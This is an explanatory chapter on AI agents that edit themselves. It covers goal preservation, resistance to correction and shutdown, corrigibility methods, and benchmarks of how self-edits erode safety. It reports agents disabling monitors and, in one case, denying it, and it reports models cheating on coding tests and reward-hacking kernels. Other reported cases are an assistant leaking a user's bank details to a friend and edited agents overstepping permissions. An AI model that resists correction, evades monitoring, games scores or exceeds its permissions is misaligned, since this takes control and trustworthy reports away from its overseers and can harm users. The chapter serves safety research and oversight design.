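An agent that can write itself a new tool may also be able to rewrite its goals. The research agent might start out trying to give accurate answers but, after many edits, try only to give answers that users like. According to one influential argument, a capable agent would prevent this on its own, because it would judge the change by its current goals.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

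*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning books, its future self would work against everything it now values, so it has a strong reason to refuse.

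The argument covers only final goals. Bostrom (2012) calls the tendency to preserve them "goal-content integrity" in *The Superintelligent Will* and notes that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns. The research agent, for example, can switch to a better database without caring any less about accuracy.

Omohundro and Bostrom describe exceptions. An agent might delete part of its utility function if that part takes up a lot of storage and will probably never matter. It might also adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they will make deals with it. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a machine that wants only paperclips and receives an order to value ecosystems instead. If obeying would lead to more paperclips than refusing, the machine rewrites its goal.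 In all these cases, the agent changes its goals because the change serves its current ones.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality alone doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is irrational if it neglects the means to a goal it has, but once it drops the goal, it is no longer neglecting the means to a goal it has. This seems right, but it doesn't determine what an agent will do, which depends on how the agent compares futures. An agent that uses its present goals to compare whole futures makes the comparison before its goals change, and will usually turn the change down.

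### Three agents and a tempting edit

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put the argument into mathematical form. In their model, each action has two parts:

$$a_t = (\breve{a}_t,\ u_{t+1})$$

The first part acts on the world, and the second sets the utility function that the agent uses from the next step on. In another version, the second part sets the next policy instead. The agent can make any such change at any time, which exaggerates what real agents can do.

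Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with "return 1", which gives every outcome the highest possible score. Whether it uses the command depends on how it calculates the value *Q* of an action:

$$\begin{aligned} Q^{\text{hedonistic}} &= E\left[u_{t+1}(h) + \gamma V^{\pi}(h)\right] \\ Q^{\text{ignorant}} &= E\left[u_t(h) + \gamma V^{\pi}(h)\right] \\ Q^{\text{realistic}} &= E\left[u_t(h) + \gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}(h)\right] \end{aligned}$$

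Here *h* is the history so far, including the result of the action, and *V* is the value of what follows, calculated the same way. A hedonistic agent scores each outcome with the utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent scores every outcome with its present utility function and assumes that its present policy π will keep making the decisions. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts the decisions of the policy it will have after the change, π_{t+1}.

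Suppose the research agent has two questions to answer, its discount factor is 0.9, and its utility is the accuracy of each answer. Accuracy averages 0.8 for answers it checks and 0.3 for guesses. The agent always checks its first answer, and at the same time it can replace its utility function with one that always gives 1. After the replacement it would rate every answer equally, so assume it would guess the second.

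| Agent | Value of keeping its function | Value of swapping | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.90 | Swaps |
| Ignorant | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 1.07 | Keeps |

Only the realistic agent correctly predicts how much it would lose, by the original standard, if it made the swap. The ignorant agent sees no difference, so it might swap by accident. The hedonistic agent chooses to swap, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it could end up caring only about surviving to keep getting perfect scores.

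They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. For a realistic agent whose first policy π₁ is optimal, they prove that

$$Q_1^{\text{realistic}}\left(h, \pi_t(h)\right) = Q_1^{\text{realistic}}\left(h, \pi_1(h)\right)$$

for every history *h* that the agent actually reaches. Judged by the original utility function, each later policy π_t therefore acts as well as the first one would have. The agent gives every possible observation some probability, so a successor that would act worse after any of them has a lower expected value, and an optimal agent won't choose it. The designers don't have to penalise self-modification, which leaves the agent free to make useful edits, such as ones that speed it up.

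*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012; submitted in 2011) had already proved a related result. An agent that changes its policy only for a strict improvement will never change it, provided that its discount factor is constant and the environment cannot read or alter its program. This rule would stop even the ignorant agent from swapping, because the swap appears to gain it nothing. But the result depends on how the agent breaks ties, whereas a realistic agent does no harm however it breaks them.

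Neither result rules out an agent tampering with the information it receives. A realistic chess agent would leave its utility function alone, but it might alter the chess program to report wins that never happened. Omohundro makes a similar point about a robot whose goal is to raise the number on its win counter, which it can change directly without playing chess.

### How small errors grow

Everitt and colleagues assume an agent that always makes the best choice, which no real agent does. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model to study agents that optimise imperfectly, have a slightly wrong utility function, hold slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or discount the future too heavily.

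Only imperfect optimisation gets worse over time. Suppose the agent's choices at the start cost it at most ε in total expected utility. By step *t*, the loss from then onwards can be as large as

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

where 1/(1 − γ) is the most utility that any agent could collect. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, the possible loss grows tenfold about every 22 steps. From step 67 it can reach 10, which is everything.

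Discounting causes this growth. At a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 10 that begins at step 67 counts for less than 0.01 at the start. An agent with a margin of error of 0.01 may therefore accept an edit that ruins its distant future. If the designers discount the future as the agent does, they have lost almost nothing. But they may have chosen the discount factor only to make the calculations manageable, in which case the loss is real. A factor of 0.99 delays the worst case to about step 900.

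The other three imperfections have limits that don't grow:

| Imperfection | Example | Limit on the loss | Most the agent could collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong utility function | Each utility is off by up to 0.01 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Wrong beliefs | Each prediction is off by up to 0.01 | 1.65 | 10 |
| Wrong discount factor | The agent uses 0.9 instead of 0.99 | 87 | 100 |

An agent with one of these faults still chooses perfectly by its own standards, so it has no reason to make itself worse. But a loss that doesn't grow can still be very large. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values the next seven steps more than everything after them, so it might sacrifice a long and valuable future for a short gain.

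These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't predict that every imperfect optimiser will decline this way. They also leave out people who might notice the problem and correct the agent. But language-model agents are imperfect optimisers, so the theorem about perfect agents gives little reason to expect them to keep their goals unaided.

### Objective, evaluator and behaviour

In these models, a single utility function states the goal, scores the outcomes and guides the agent's choices. In a language-model agent, these jobs belong to different parts, so "the agent kept its goals" could mean any of the following:

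- **The stated objective stays the same.** The research agent's instructions still tell it to give accurate answers.
- **The evaluator stays the same.** The same program still grades the answers in the same way.
- **The behaviour still serves the original purpose.** The agent still gives people accurate answers, even to questions unlike any it has met before.

An agent can keep its objective and its evaluator while its behaviour drifts from their original purpose. If the evaluator rewards citations, the agent may learn to add references it hasn't read. Pu and colleagues report that the scores used to accept edits can rise while independently measured correctness falls. Changing the evaluator, on the other hand, may serve the original purpose better if the new one checks what the references say.

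Everitt and colleagues' theorem is about preserving the agent's utility function, which they assume captures what the designers want. If the designers wrote down their original purpose badly, the theorem can't show that the agent's behaviour serves it.

A learned orchestrator fits none of the three formal agents exactly. EvoSteer's orchestrator, for example, follows a policy trained on scores from a separate program and doesn't consult a utility function before each edit. Everitt and colleagues don't count ordinary Q-learning as self-modification, because in their model a learner that follows one fixed rule has a single policy throughout.

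Training could still lead the same orchestrator to behave in ways resembling each of the three agents, depending on the edit. If an edit does its damage before a fixed program scores the run, training discourages the edit, much as a realistic agent would avoid it. If the damage comes only in later tasks that don't affect the score, the orchestrator will treat the edit as harmless, as an ignorant agent would. If the orchestrator can alter the scoring program, training will reinforce edits that raise the recorded score, which a hedonistic agent would choose.

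### Letting the evaluator change

The risk of hedonistic behaviour is a good reason to put the evaluator in the fixed core, but a fixed evaluator can become less useful over time. Once agents pass nearly every test, their scores no longer show which edits help. A long search may also find ways to pass the tests without doing the task. Some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, may have no direct test.

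Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, therefore let evaluators evolve alongside the agents they judge. The name refers to a hypothesis in biology that each species must keep adapting because its competitors do. The search runs in periods called epochs:

1. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator, such as an AI paper reviewer, grades all the agents.
2. The search also produces new evaluators and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of cases with known answers. For reviewers, these are papers with known accept or reject decisions.
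3. At the end of the epoch, a new evaluator replaces the old one if it does better on the anchor.
4. The program erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, so it never mixes marks from two graders.

The comparison in step 3 uses a cautious estimate of accuracy, which penalises evaluators with few results. If the estimate is the 5th percentile, as in the paper's coding results, a reviewer with 9 of 10 cases right counts as about 64% accurate, while one with 80 of 100 right counts as about 73% accurate. Iacob and colleagues also prove that if no estimate is off by more than 2 points, a new evaluator can be at most 4 points worse on the anchor than the one it replaces.

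In coding, an evolving reviewer graded each agent's work alongside ordinary tests. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, the best agent passed 82.1% of the tasks held back from the search, compared with 75.0% for a similar search with a fixed evaluator. This is the clearest evidence for the approach, because the final score came from tests that didn't depend on the evolving reviewer.

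The evidence on writing is weaker. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers written by the best agent from the new method, compared with 21.8% for the fixed-evaluator search. But the individual reviewers' acceptance rates for the new agent's papers ranged from 5% to 86%, and no human reviewer read any of them. In proof writing, the best new agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, and an existing system designed by people averaged 4.07. This difference is well within the margin of error, and it disappears without the grader that the new method produced.

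Changing the evaluator can also correct a bias. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted, then rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates, but its accuracy on the anchor was 80%, lower than the lenient reviewer's. By rewarding rejection, the researchers treated the accepted papers as bad, though some may have been good.

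The main argument against changing the evaluator is that the agent can lose its standard for measuring improvement. Suppose the old grader gives the research agent 60%, and a new grader gives an edited version 75%. The agent may have improved, or the new grader may be more lenient. If the old grader gives the edited version only 58%, the agent has not improved by the original standard. The scores don't show which grader is right, so someone has to decide on other grounds.

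*Deconstructing Superintelligence* (2026) considers the extreme case of this problem, a system that can edit both its evaluation criterion and the machinery it uses to represent itself. There is then no unconditional way to tell whether it is still the same system. The Red Queen Gödel Machine avoids this extreme because its anchor stays fixed, so it doesn't fully enter Koch's evaluative regime. But an anchor made from past human decisions may become a poor guide as agents produce work unlike anything in it. People would then need to add new cases, which the agents shouldn't be able to choose.

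### Correcting a wrong goal

An agent that resists changes to its goals will also resist corrections to them. Suppose the designers realise that they should have rewarded the research agent for admitting uncertainty, and they ask to replace its utility function. A realistic agent has a reason to refuse, because the change would lower its score on the original measure. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that a realistic agent may have an incentive to stop learning if its utility function is meant to change as it learns about human values.

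*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions how general this resistance would be. Staying in operation may help an agent achieve a particular goal, but an agent may have many conflicting goals, and we can't predict that it will resist shutdown without knowing how it balances them. This is a good reason not to assume that every agent will resist, but it doesn't show that any particular agent will accept correction.

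Designers could keep the goal in the fixed core and let people change it through a protected channel. Omohundro doubts that barriers would stop a very capable agent, because it would treat them as problems to solve. For example, an agent that couldn't modify its own code might build another agent to do what it wanted. Other proposals therefore try to remove the agent's reason to resist.

One proposal makes the agent uncertain about what people want, so that it treats a shutdown request as useful information. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, points out that this works only if the agent is already trying to do what people want. Hudson's method turns almost any goal into a corrigible version, meaning one that gives the agent no incentive to avoid corrections sent through approved channels.

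The method first lets the agent refuse corrections at no cost. It then rewards each action as if the agent had refused, plus a small bonus for accepting:

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}[i = 1]$$

Here *a*₀ means taking an action while refusing corrections, and *a*₁ means taking the same action while accepting them. *Q_G* is the value under the original goal, and δ is the bonus, which the agent receives only when *i* is 1. The agent receives this reward immediately and gives later rewards no weight, so it gains nothing by protecting its future goals.

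Suppose a robot can walk straight to a target or first press a button that blocks shutdown requests. Under its original goal, the direct route is worth 0.9 if it refuses shutdown and 0.5 if it accepts, while pressing the button first is worth 0.8 either way. Now suppose the reward for accepting is changed to the value of refusing on the same route plus a bonus of 0.01. Accepting is then worth 0.91 on the direct route and 0.81 on the detour. Refusing on the direct route is worth only 0.90, so the robot walks straight to the target and accepts shutdown. Simply punishing refusal would have made it press the button, and a large reward for accepting could have led it to provoke shutdown requests.

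Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the new, corrigible goal in their prompts. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When told they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time with the ordinary goal and 1% of the time with the corrigible one. They still tried to cheat on about 92% of the tasks. The method made the models easier to stop without giving them a better goal. No one has shown that it keeps working through a long series of self-edits.

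Each time an agent edits itself, it creates a successor that must also accept correction. Hudson extends the method by penalising actions that create agents without this property, but the proof assumes a known list of those actions. Rice's theorem suggests that no program could produce a complete and correct list for arbitrary code, so designers would have to allow only edits they know preserve the property.

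An agent may accept a correction but fail to apply it to new cases, so Wang and colleagues would test edited agents with a fixed batch of corrections.

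## Testing whether safe behaviour survives the edits

Giving an edited agent a batch of corrections tests whether people can still steer it. Other harms that the ordinary score misses, such as leaked private information or cheating, need a separate experiment. The main difficulty is telling harm caused by the edits from mistakes the agent would have made anyway.

### An edited agent and its twin

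The basic experiment compares two copies of the same agent:

1. Both copies work through the same series of tasks. One may edit itself, and the other, its twin, may not.
2. The tester switches off editing in the first copy so that it can't change during the test.
3. Both copies take the same safety tests, several times each, because language-model agents behave differently from run to run.
4. A separate program scores their safety, and neither copy sees the result.
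5. For each failure that only the edited copy makes, the tester undoes one edit at a time and repeats the test.

The twin is necessary because no agent is perfectly safe even before it edits itself. If the edited research agent reveals confidential notes in 12 of 100 tests and its twin does so in 5, the edits account for about 7 of the 12 failures. The score has to stay hidden from the agent because it edits itself in response to feedback. If it could see which answers lost marks, it might write a rule that fits only those tests.

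Undoing edits one at a time can mislead testers when edits interact. Suppose one edit lets Solve read private files and another tells it to quote its sources in full. If Solve leaks private text only when both edits are present, undoing either one stops the leak. But if two edits would each cause the leak alone, undoing just one doesn't stop it, and the tester may wrongly conclude that neither causes it. Adding each edit separately to the twin would show that both do.

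### SEABench

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) follows most of these steps. The agent is a personal assistant to a fictional user, Alice Chen, and has 89 files of her emails, calendars, contacts, finances and health records. In each sequence of tasks, it can edit one of three things: its tools and skills, its memory, or its "controller files", which hold its standing instructions and procedures.

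The tests look for four kinds of harm:

- **Privacy violation:** the agent shares more than the task or the recipient requires.
- **Contextual boundary collapse:** it applies information or rules from one setting in another where they don't belong.
- **Hallucination:** it presents incomplete evidence as fact.
- **Guardrail erosion:** it becomes more willing to act without approval or confirmation.

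There are 48 sequences, one for each combination of three editable parts, four harms and four areas of work. Each sequence has five ordinary requests, during which the agent may edit itself, and five safety tests, which makes 480 tasks in all. The agent gets up to three attempts at each ordinary request and learns whether it completed it, but it never sees a safety score. Every safety test has a safe solution.

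In one sequence, an agent running on Grok 4.3 wrote itself a permanent rule to include complete insurance identifiers in all benefits paperwork. Alice later asked it to tell a friend that she might be late for dinner. Its message included her insurance numbers, bank balance and account number. The twin handled the same request safely.

This example also shows that failure can be hard to define. Alice's request asked the agent to include her member IDs and "the specific banking details", so it arguably did as it was told. Das and colleagues count the message as oversharing because the agent ignored who would receive it.

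The safety tests covered three models, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna, with 240 tests for each. The edited agents completed 47.2% of the tasks and their twins completed 35.7%. But the edited agents failed on safety in 316 of the 720 tests (43.9%), while the twins never did.

Edits to tools and skills had the highest failure rate, at 55.8%, compared with 38.8% for controller files and 37.1% for memory. One agent built a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. Harm from tool edits is also hard to spot in an agent's written reasoning. A monitor that read Kimi's reasoning caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that followed edits to memory or controller files, but only 55% of those that followed edits to tools.

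### How the search affects the numbers

The twins have a perfect record because of how the researchers chose the tests. For each sequence, they started with 12 candidate safety tests and kept five that an unedited agent had completed safely. A language model then rewrote each test up to five times to find a version that the edited agent would fail and its twin would pass. The edited agents' 316 failures, compared with none for the twins, therefore show that such failures exist, but not how common they are.

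The full set of versions tried gives a fairer comparison. The edited agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and the twins failed 833 (24.3%), a gap of 7.9 percentage points.

| | Twin failed | Twin was safe |
|---|---|---|
| Edited agent failed | 591 | 514 |
| Edited agent was safe | 242 | 2,088 |

More than half of the edited agents' failures were on versions that the twin also failed. On 242 versions, or 7%, only the twin failed. If versions were independent, a search through six versions of each test would find at least one that only the twin failed for about 35% of tests. Such a search can therefore find many striking contrasts that the edits did not cause.

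Das and colleagues calculate, though, that an imbalance as large as 514 to 242 would arise by chance only about twice in 10²³ trials. That figure overstates the evidence, because many versions were rewrites of one another, but the edits probably did make the agents less safe on these tests. The gap may be smaller on ordinary requests, because the search favoured cases where the edited agents failed. To measure the gap on ordinary requests, researchers would need to choose the tests before seeing how the agents behaved.

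The results also depend on a language model's judgments. Kimi K2.5 did all the judging, rewrote the tests and was one of the three models tested. GPT 5.6 Sol checked 1,360 of Kimi's safety judgments and confirmed 93.6% of the failures Kimi had reported. Kimi had caught 96.7% of the failures GPT identified. People checked only 70 judgments and found two false alarms and no missed failures. Errors this small wouldn't create a 7.9-point gap if they affected both agents equally, but 70 judgments are too few to show whether they do.

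Another judge decided whether an earlier edit had contributed to each failure. Das and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can link failures only to self-editing as a whole. To attribute a failure to a particular edit, they would need to compare the edited agent with one that differed only in that edit.

### Following a skill from writing to harm

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, come closer to tracing individual edits by letting only the agent's skill library persist between tasks. Every task starts with a new conversation and a clean set of files, so any lasting change in behaviour must come through a saved skill. The researchers record every version of the library and check separately whether the agent wrote an unsafe skill, whether it retrieved that skill in a later task, and whether it caused harm by following it.

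In their example, a user asks a coding agent for a script that sends local settings files to a team server, and tells it to save the script as the standard method. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard scripts. The agent follows this saved skill and writes a script that sends a settings file to an outside address. Without the skill, it handles the same request safely.

The benchmark has 25 episodes of 21 tasks each. In each episode, nine tasks are malicious, nine are related but harmless, and the last three are harmless tasks in a new session. The malicious tasks make it a harsher test than SEABench. The researchers tried 21 combinations of agents and skill-learning methods. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, and in 15 the harm continued into the new session. Learning skills improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 combinations but increased harm on malicious tasks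 in 17, so choosing a method by performance alone could easily favour an unsafe one.

Knowing which step failed helps in choosing a remedy. Mao and colleagues added checks to one agent, OpenClaw, when it wrote a skill and again when it retrieved one. In the new session, the share of tasks in which the agent retrieved an unsafe skill fell from 35.3% to 8.7%, and the share that ended in harm fell from 21.3% to 4.0%.

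### Misevolution

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) named this problem "misevolution" in an earlier study, *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They looked at agents that changed their model weights, memory, tools or workflow. They mostly ran existing safety benchmarks before and after the changes.

One coding agent spent three rounds fixing software bugs and saved notes on the strategies that worked. Before it had the notes, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With them, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its notes as references, not rules, raised refusals to only 66.9%.

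In another experiment, AFlow searched for a better coding workflow for 20 rounds. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although nothing in the new workflow looked dangerous. The workflow generated three answers to each request, and a selection step then tended to choose more detailed answers, which could be more harmful when the request was to write malicious software.

When models trained on data they had generated themselves, their safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. A customer-service agent that learned through its memory stayed stable until round 60 and then suddenly got worse. According to its logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and begun to associate refunds with high ratings. The memory of that refund plausibly caused the failure, but the researchers would have had to delete it and repeat the test to confirm this.

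A simple before-and-after test also leaves other explanations open. The coding agent's notes added text to its prompt, and perhaps any technical text of that length would have made it refuse less often. A twin with neutral notes of the same length could settle this. In the experiment on tools, agents built on eight models wrote or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The experiment did not compare them with agents that didn't save tools, so it doesn't show how much harm came from saving them.

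### Why a known failure can keep running

An agent may repeat a failure even after it has been found. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the editor fixed to study why failures persist. The editor, a language model, repeatedly changed small programs that had to check for permission before actions such as writing to a file. It tried to make the programs cheaper to run without breaking the rules.

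The simulated environment recorded every protected action, so these experiments didn't need a model as a judge. A program couldn't pass by refusing everything, since it also had to complete all the permitted work. One set of tests determined which programs were eligible to run, and a separate hidden set measured the results.

A typical edit saved money by remembering a permission and checking it again only when its version number changed. The edit passed every test. The researchers then changed the rules so that someone further up the chain could withdraw the permission without changing the number. Of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 became unsafe, while the original programs stayed correct because they checked the permission every time.

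Many of the unsafe programs then stayed in use because of their old scores. Of 48 runs with archives, based on the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system called OpenEvolve, 22 were still selecting an unsafe program after 100 edits. Each of those 22 archives contained a correct program, but the unsafe one ranked higher on tests from before the rule change.

In a shorter comparison of 60 edits, 22 programs were unsafe on the main tests under the old scores, and none were under the updated scores. On new combinations of events, the number was 25 under the old scores and 3 under the updated ones. Updating the scores therefore prevented most failures, but the main tests missed the few that remained.

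A failure can also persist because of a common rule that keeps the current program when it and all the proposed edits fail. In all 14 direct comparisons where this happened, the rule left an unsafe program running, and switching back to the original program restored safety.

Recovery also depends on which program the editor works from. The researchers gave three models 42 failed programs and had them either edit the failed version or start again from the original. After six rounds, 14 programs were still unsafe when the edits began from the failed version, and only one when they began from the original. The choice mattered much less for stronger editors. Even from the failed versions, GPT-5.6 Sol repaired all 42 programs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired all but one.

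Preserving safe behaviour limited the efficiency gains. In a longer experiment, the researchers followed 288 programs through 12 rounds of edits. When full testing began only in the fourth round, the edits reduced the resources needed to run the programs by 60.9%, but only 193 programs ended up fully correct. When full testing began at the start, all 288 were correct and the reduction was 43.4%. These figures exclude the resources used for testing, which exceed the savings if each version does only a little work before the next edit.

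These programs had exact rules for what they were allowed to do. Tests of a personal assistant will miss more, because it has no equally exact rule for what to tell a friend.

### When editing reduced cheating

Self-editing doesn't always make behaviour worse. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) spent eight days running AIDE², which rewrites a research agent's code. It proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. They then tested three versions for reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it is supposed to measure.

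The tests involved kernels, small programs that do calculations on a graphics chip. The agent could see how fast each kernel ran on its own. The researchers then put the kernel into a program that trains a neural network. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel had seemed more than 2% faster but then crashed or lost over half of that gain. They tested 38 combinations of kernels and networks, averaging over three runs.

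The rate was 55% for the original agent, 39% for the version accepted at step 47 and 32% for the one accepted at step 85. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years had a rate of 39%. AIDE² had not used kernel tasks to choose its rewrites, and its selection process did not directly reward a lower rate.

The selection process may still have helped. AIDE² judged each rewrite on results that the research agent couldn't see. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current agent on the visible score. A system that relied on that score might have kept them. The final agent also reminded its model that a hidden test would score its solutions and that it should prefer ones that work more generally. Srikanth and colleagues can't say which rewrites reduced the cheating.

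The fall from 55% to 32% is a difference of nine out of 38 combinations, so a few borderline kernels could change the result. The measure also counts only apparent speed gains that don't last. An agent that never found a faster kernel would score a perfect 0%, so the rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many real gains each agent found.

AIDE² also repaired a scoring script that abandoned a whole set of tests whenever one failed. The repair seems to have been useful, but it shows that the agent's edits could affect the scoring, so a less helpful edit might have raised the agent's own score.

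### Why the results differ

The studies differ in what the agents edited, how the researchers chose which edits to keep, and how they looked for failures.

| Study | What changed | What guided the changes | How researchers looked for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | An assistant's instructions, memory or tools | Feedback on task completion | A search for tests that only the edited agent failed |
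| Shao and colleagues | Weights, memory, tools or workflow | Mostly task results and user feedback | Existing benchmarks and specially written cases |
| Zhang and colleagues | Small programs that check permissions | Cost and tests of correctness | Hidden tests, some after a change of rules |
| Srikanth and colleagues | A research agent's code | Hidden grades on research tasks | A set of kernel tasks not used for selection |

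The most important difference is probably how well the score measured the harm. AIDE²'s hidden grade penalised solutions that did well on visible tests but failed elsewhere, and reward hacking on kernels is the same kind of failure. In SEABench, the feedback covered only whether the agents had completed the task. An agent could earn better feedback by including more detail, with no indication that some of it was private. Hiding that score wouldn't have protected Alice's bank details unless the score also covered privacy.

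The edits also differed in the range of later tasks they affected. AIDE² changed how an agent searches for better code, and the researchers tested the change on more code. SEABench's agents wrote general rules in one setting and were then tested in others. A rule written for insurance forms is much more likely to cause trouble in a message to a friend than in another insurance form.

The headline rates aren't comparable either, because SEABench's 43.9% comes from a search for failures, while AIDE²'s 32% comes from tasks that the researchers did not adjust to make the agent fail. The falling rate shows that self-editing can reduce one kind of bad behaviour under good selection, but it is little evidence of whether the same agent would protect private information or ask before acting.

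### When to reject an edit

A tester should reject or undo an edit if any of these things happens, however much the edit improves the agent's performance:

- The edited agent fails safety tests more often than its twin, by more than chance would explain. The sequential sign test can make this decision if it compares safety failures instead of task scores.
- The edited agent does something serious and irreversible, such as sending out bank details, and stops doing it when the tester undoes the edit.
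- The edit turns a rule for one situation into a general rule, and the agent follows it where it doesn't belong.
- The edit makes the agent reuse an old permission, and the tests don't cover every way that someone could withdraw it.
- The visible score rises but the hidden score doesn't.
- The edit changes the evaluator, the safety tests or the logs. This includes apparent repairs, which a person should make instead, because the same access allows tampering of the kind seen in the Darwin Gödel Machine.
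- The edit passed its tests under old rules and fails under the current ones. If no replacement passes, the agent should return to an earlier version that does, or pause.
- The harm returns after a repair, once the agent starts editing itself again. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on whether repairs last, so the tester should let a repaired copy make more edits and then repeat the safety tests.

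## Supervising an agent that edits itself

A tester's decision to reject an edit has little effect if the agent can install the edit anyway. Before a self-editing agent starts work, the person responsible for it has to decide what it may never change, who approves its edits, how often it may make them and how to undo them.

### What the agent may never change

The fixed core should contain at least the evaluator and the log, for the reasons given earlier, along with the permissions and the stop switch. If the research agent could edit its permissions, it could give Solve an email account or let Search read private files. The stop switch has to work without the agent's cooperation, so it should cut off every sub-agent's computing power and passwords at once, from outside the agent. The program that installs approved edits also belongs in the core, because an agent that could change that program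 could skip approval.

Telling the agent to leave these parts alone is not enough. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One agent then falsely denied doing so, and OpenAI said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. The monitor should therefore run under an account that the agent can't use. An alarm should also sound if the monitor stops reporting, because a disabled monitor sends no warnings.

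Ren and colleagues recommend treating a self-improving agent as untrusted code that runs in a protected environment. They worry most that a brief attack can become permanent. Hidden instructions in a web page might mislead an ordinary agent once, but a self-editing agent might save them as a memory or build them into a tool.

One proposal would let the evaluator change, but only by adding tests, and with a record that people can audit. Even adding tests can lower the standard if the agent needs only a good average. An agent that passes 60 of 100 tests scores 60%, but if someone adds 100 easy tests and it passes them all, its score rises to 80%. The results on the old tests should therefore count separately.

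### Separate the proposer from the accepter

In their July 2026 survey, Ren and colleagues warn that an agent that both proposes and accepts its own edits "collapses into a self-confirming loop". Suppose the model behind the research agent trusts highly cited papers too much and proposes that they skip Check. If the same model reviews the proposal, it will probably approve it, because the same bias affects its review. Check then no longer catches errors in those papers, so the edit appears correct in the agent's records.

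If one model both proposes and accepts edits under different prompts, the two roles are only weakly separated, because copies of one model tend to fail on the same tasks. A better accepter uses tests with known answers, a different model or a person. The proposer should not see the accepter's tests, and it should have a limited number of attempts, since each one gives a bad edit another chance to pass by luck.

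Whoever accepts an edit also has to decide whether the agent is allowed to work in the new way. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of safety in self-evolving agents, point out that an edit's success shows that it is useful, not that it is authorised for wider use. Ren and colleagues propose accepting an edit only if it works, stays within the agent's tool permissions and holds up under random disturbances. They also recommend using a different judge to evaluate the final results, because an agent may learn the biases of the judge that guided its edits.

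### Which edits need a person, and how often

A person should review edits that give the agent more power, apply more widely than the evidence for them, or are hard to undo. Chen and colleagues describe how a piece of information can gain authority as an agent reuses it. For example, Search might read that a database is unreliable. At first this is only a claim to weigh against others. It becomes an instruction if the agent saves a rule never to use that database, and a power to act if a new tool cancels the subscription, even though the claim is no better supported than before.

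Changes to the model's weights need particular care. Ren and colleagues note that a bad prompt is easy to reverse, but a fault trained into the weights is very hard to trace. Training can also erase rare but important ways of recovering from errors. They recommend trying new behaviour in the scaffold first, training it into the weights only once it has proved stable, and then repeating the safety tests.

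The research agent's edits could go through these routes:

| Edit | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| Rewording a search for one task | Nobody, but the log records it |
| Rewording Solve's instructions permanently | Automatic tests, and a person reads a random sample |
| Adding an edge from Check to Solve, with a fixed limit on retries | Automatic tests |
| Turning one user's request into a rule for everyone | A person |
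| Adding a tool that can send, buy or delete things | A person |
| Training new weights | A person, after new safety tests |
| Changing Check or anything in the fixed core | People make the change themselves |

The fixed core should enforce a minimum time between edits and decide when each test runs. The whole agent also needs regular review. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues observe that current safety frameworks schedule new assessments around model training, so they can miss changes to the scaffold between assessments. It would be safer to schedule reviews by the number of edits, for example by reviewing the research agent after every 20 persistent edits or every month, whichever comes first. Even 20 edits form 190 pairs that might interact.

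### Why a readable edit can still surprise people

A reviewer can understand every word of an edit and still not foresee what it will do. Suppose the agent adds one sentence to Search's instructions: "Prefer sources that earlier answers have cited." This looks sensible and may improve the next few answers. But each citation makes the same source more likely to be cited again, so after hundreds of questions the agent may rely on a handful of papers. If one of them is wrong, the mistake will spread through many answers.

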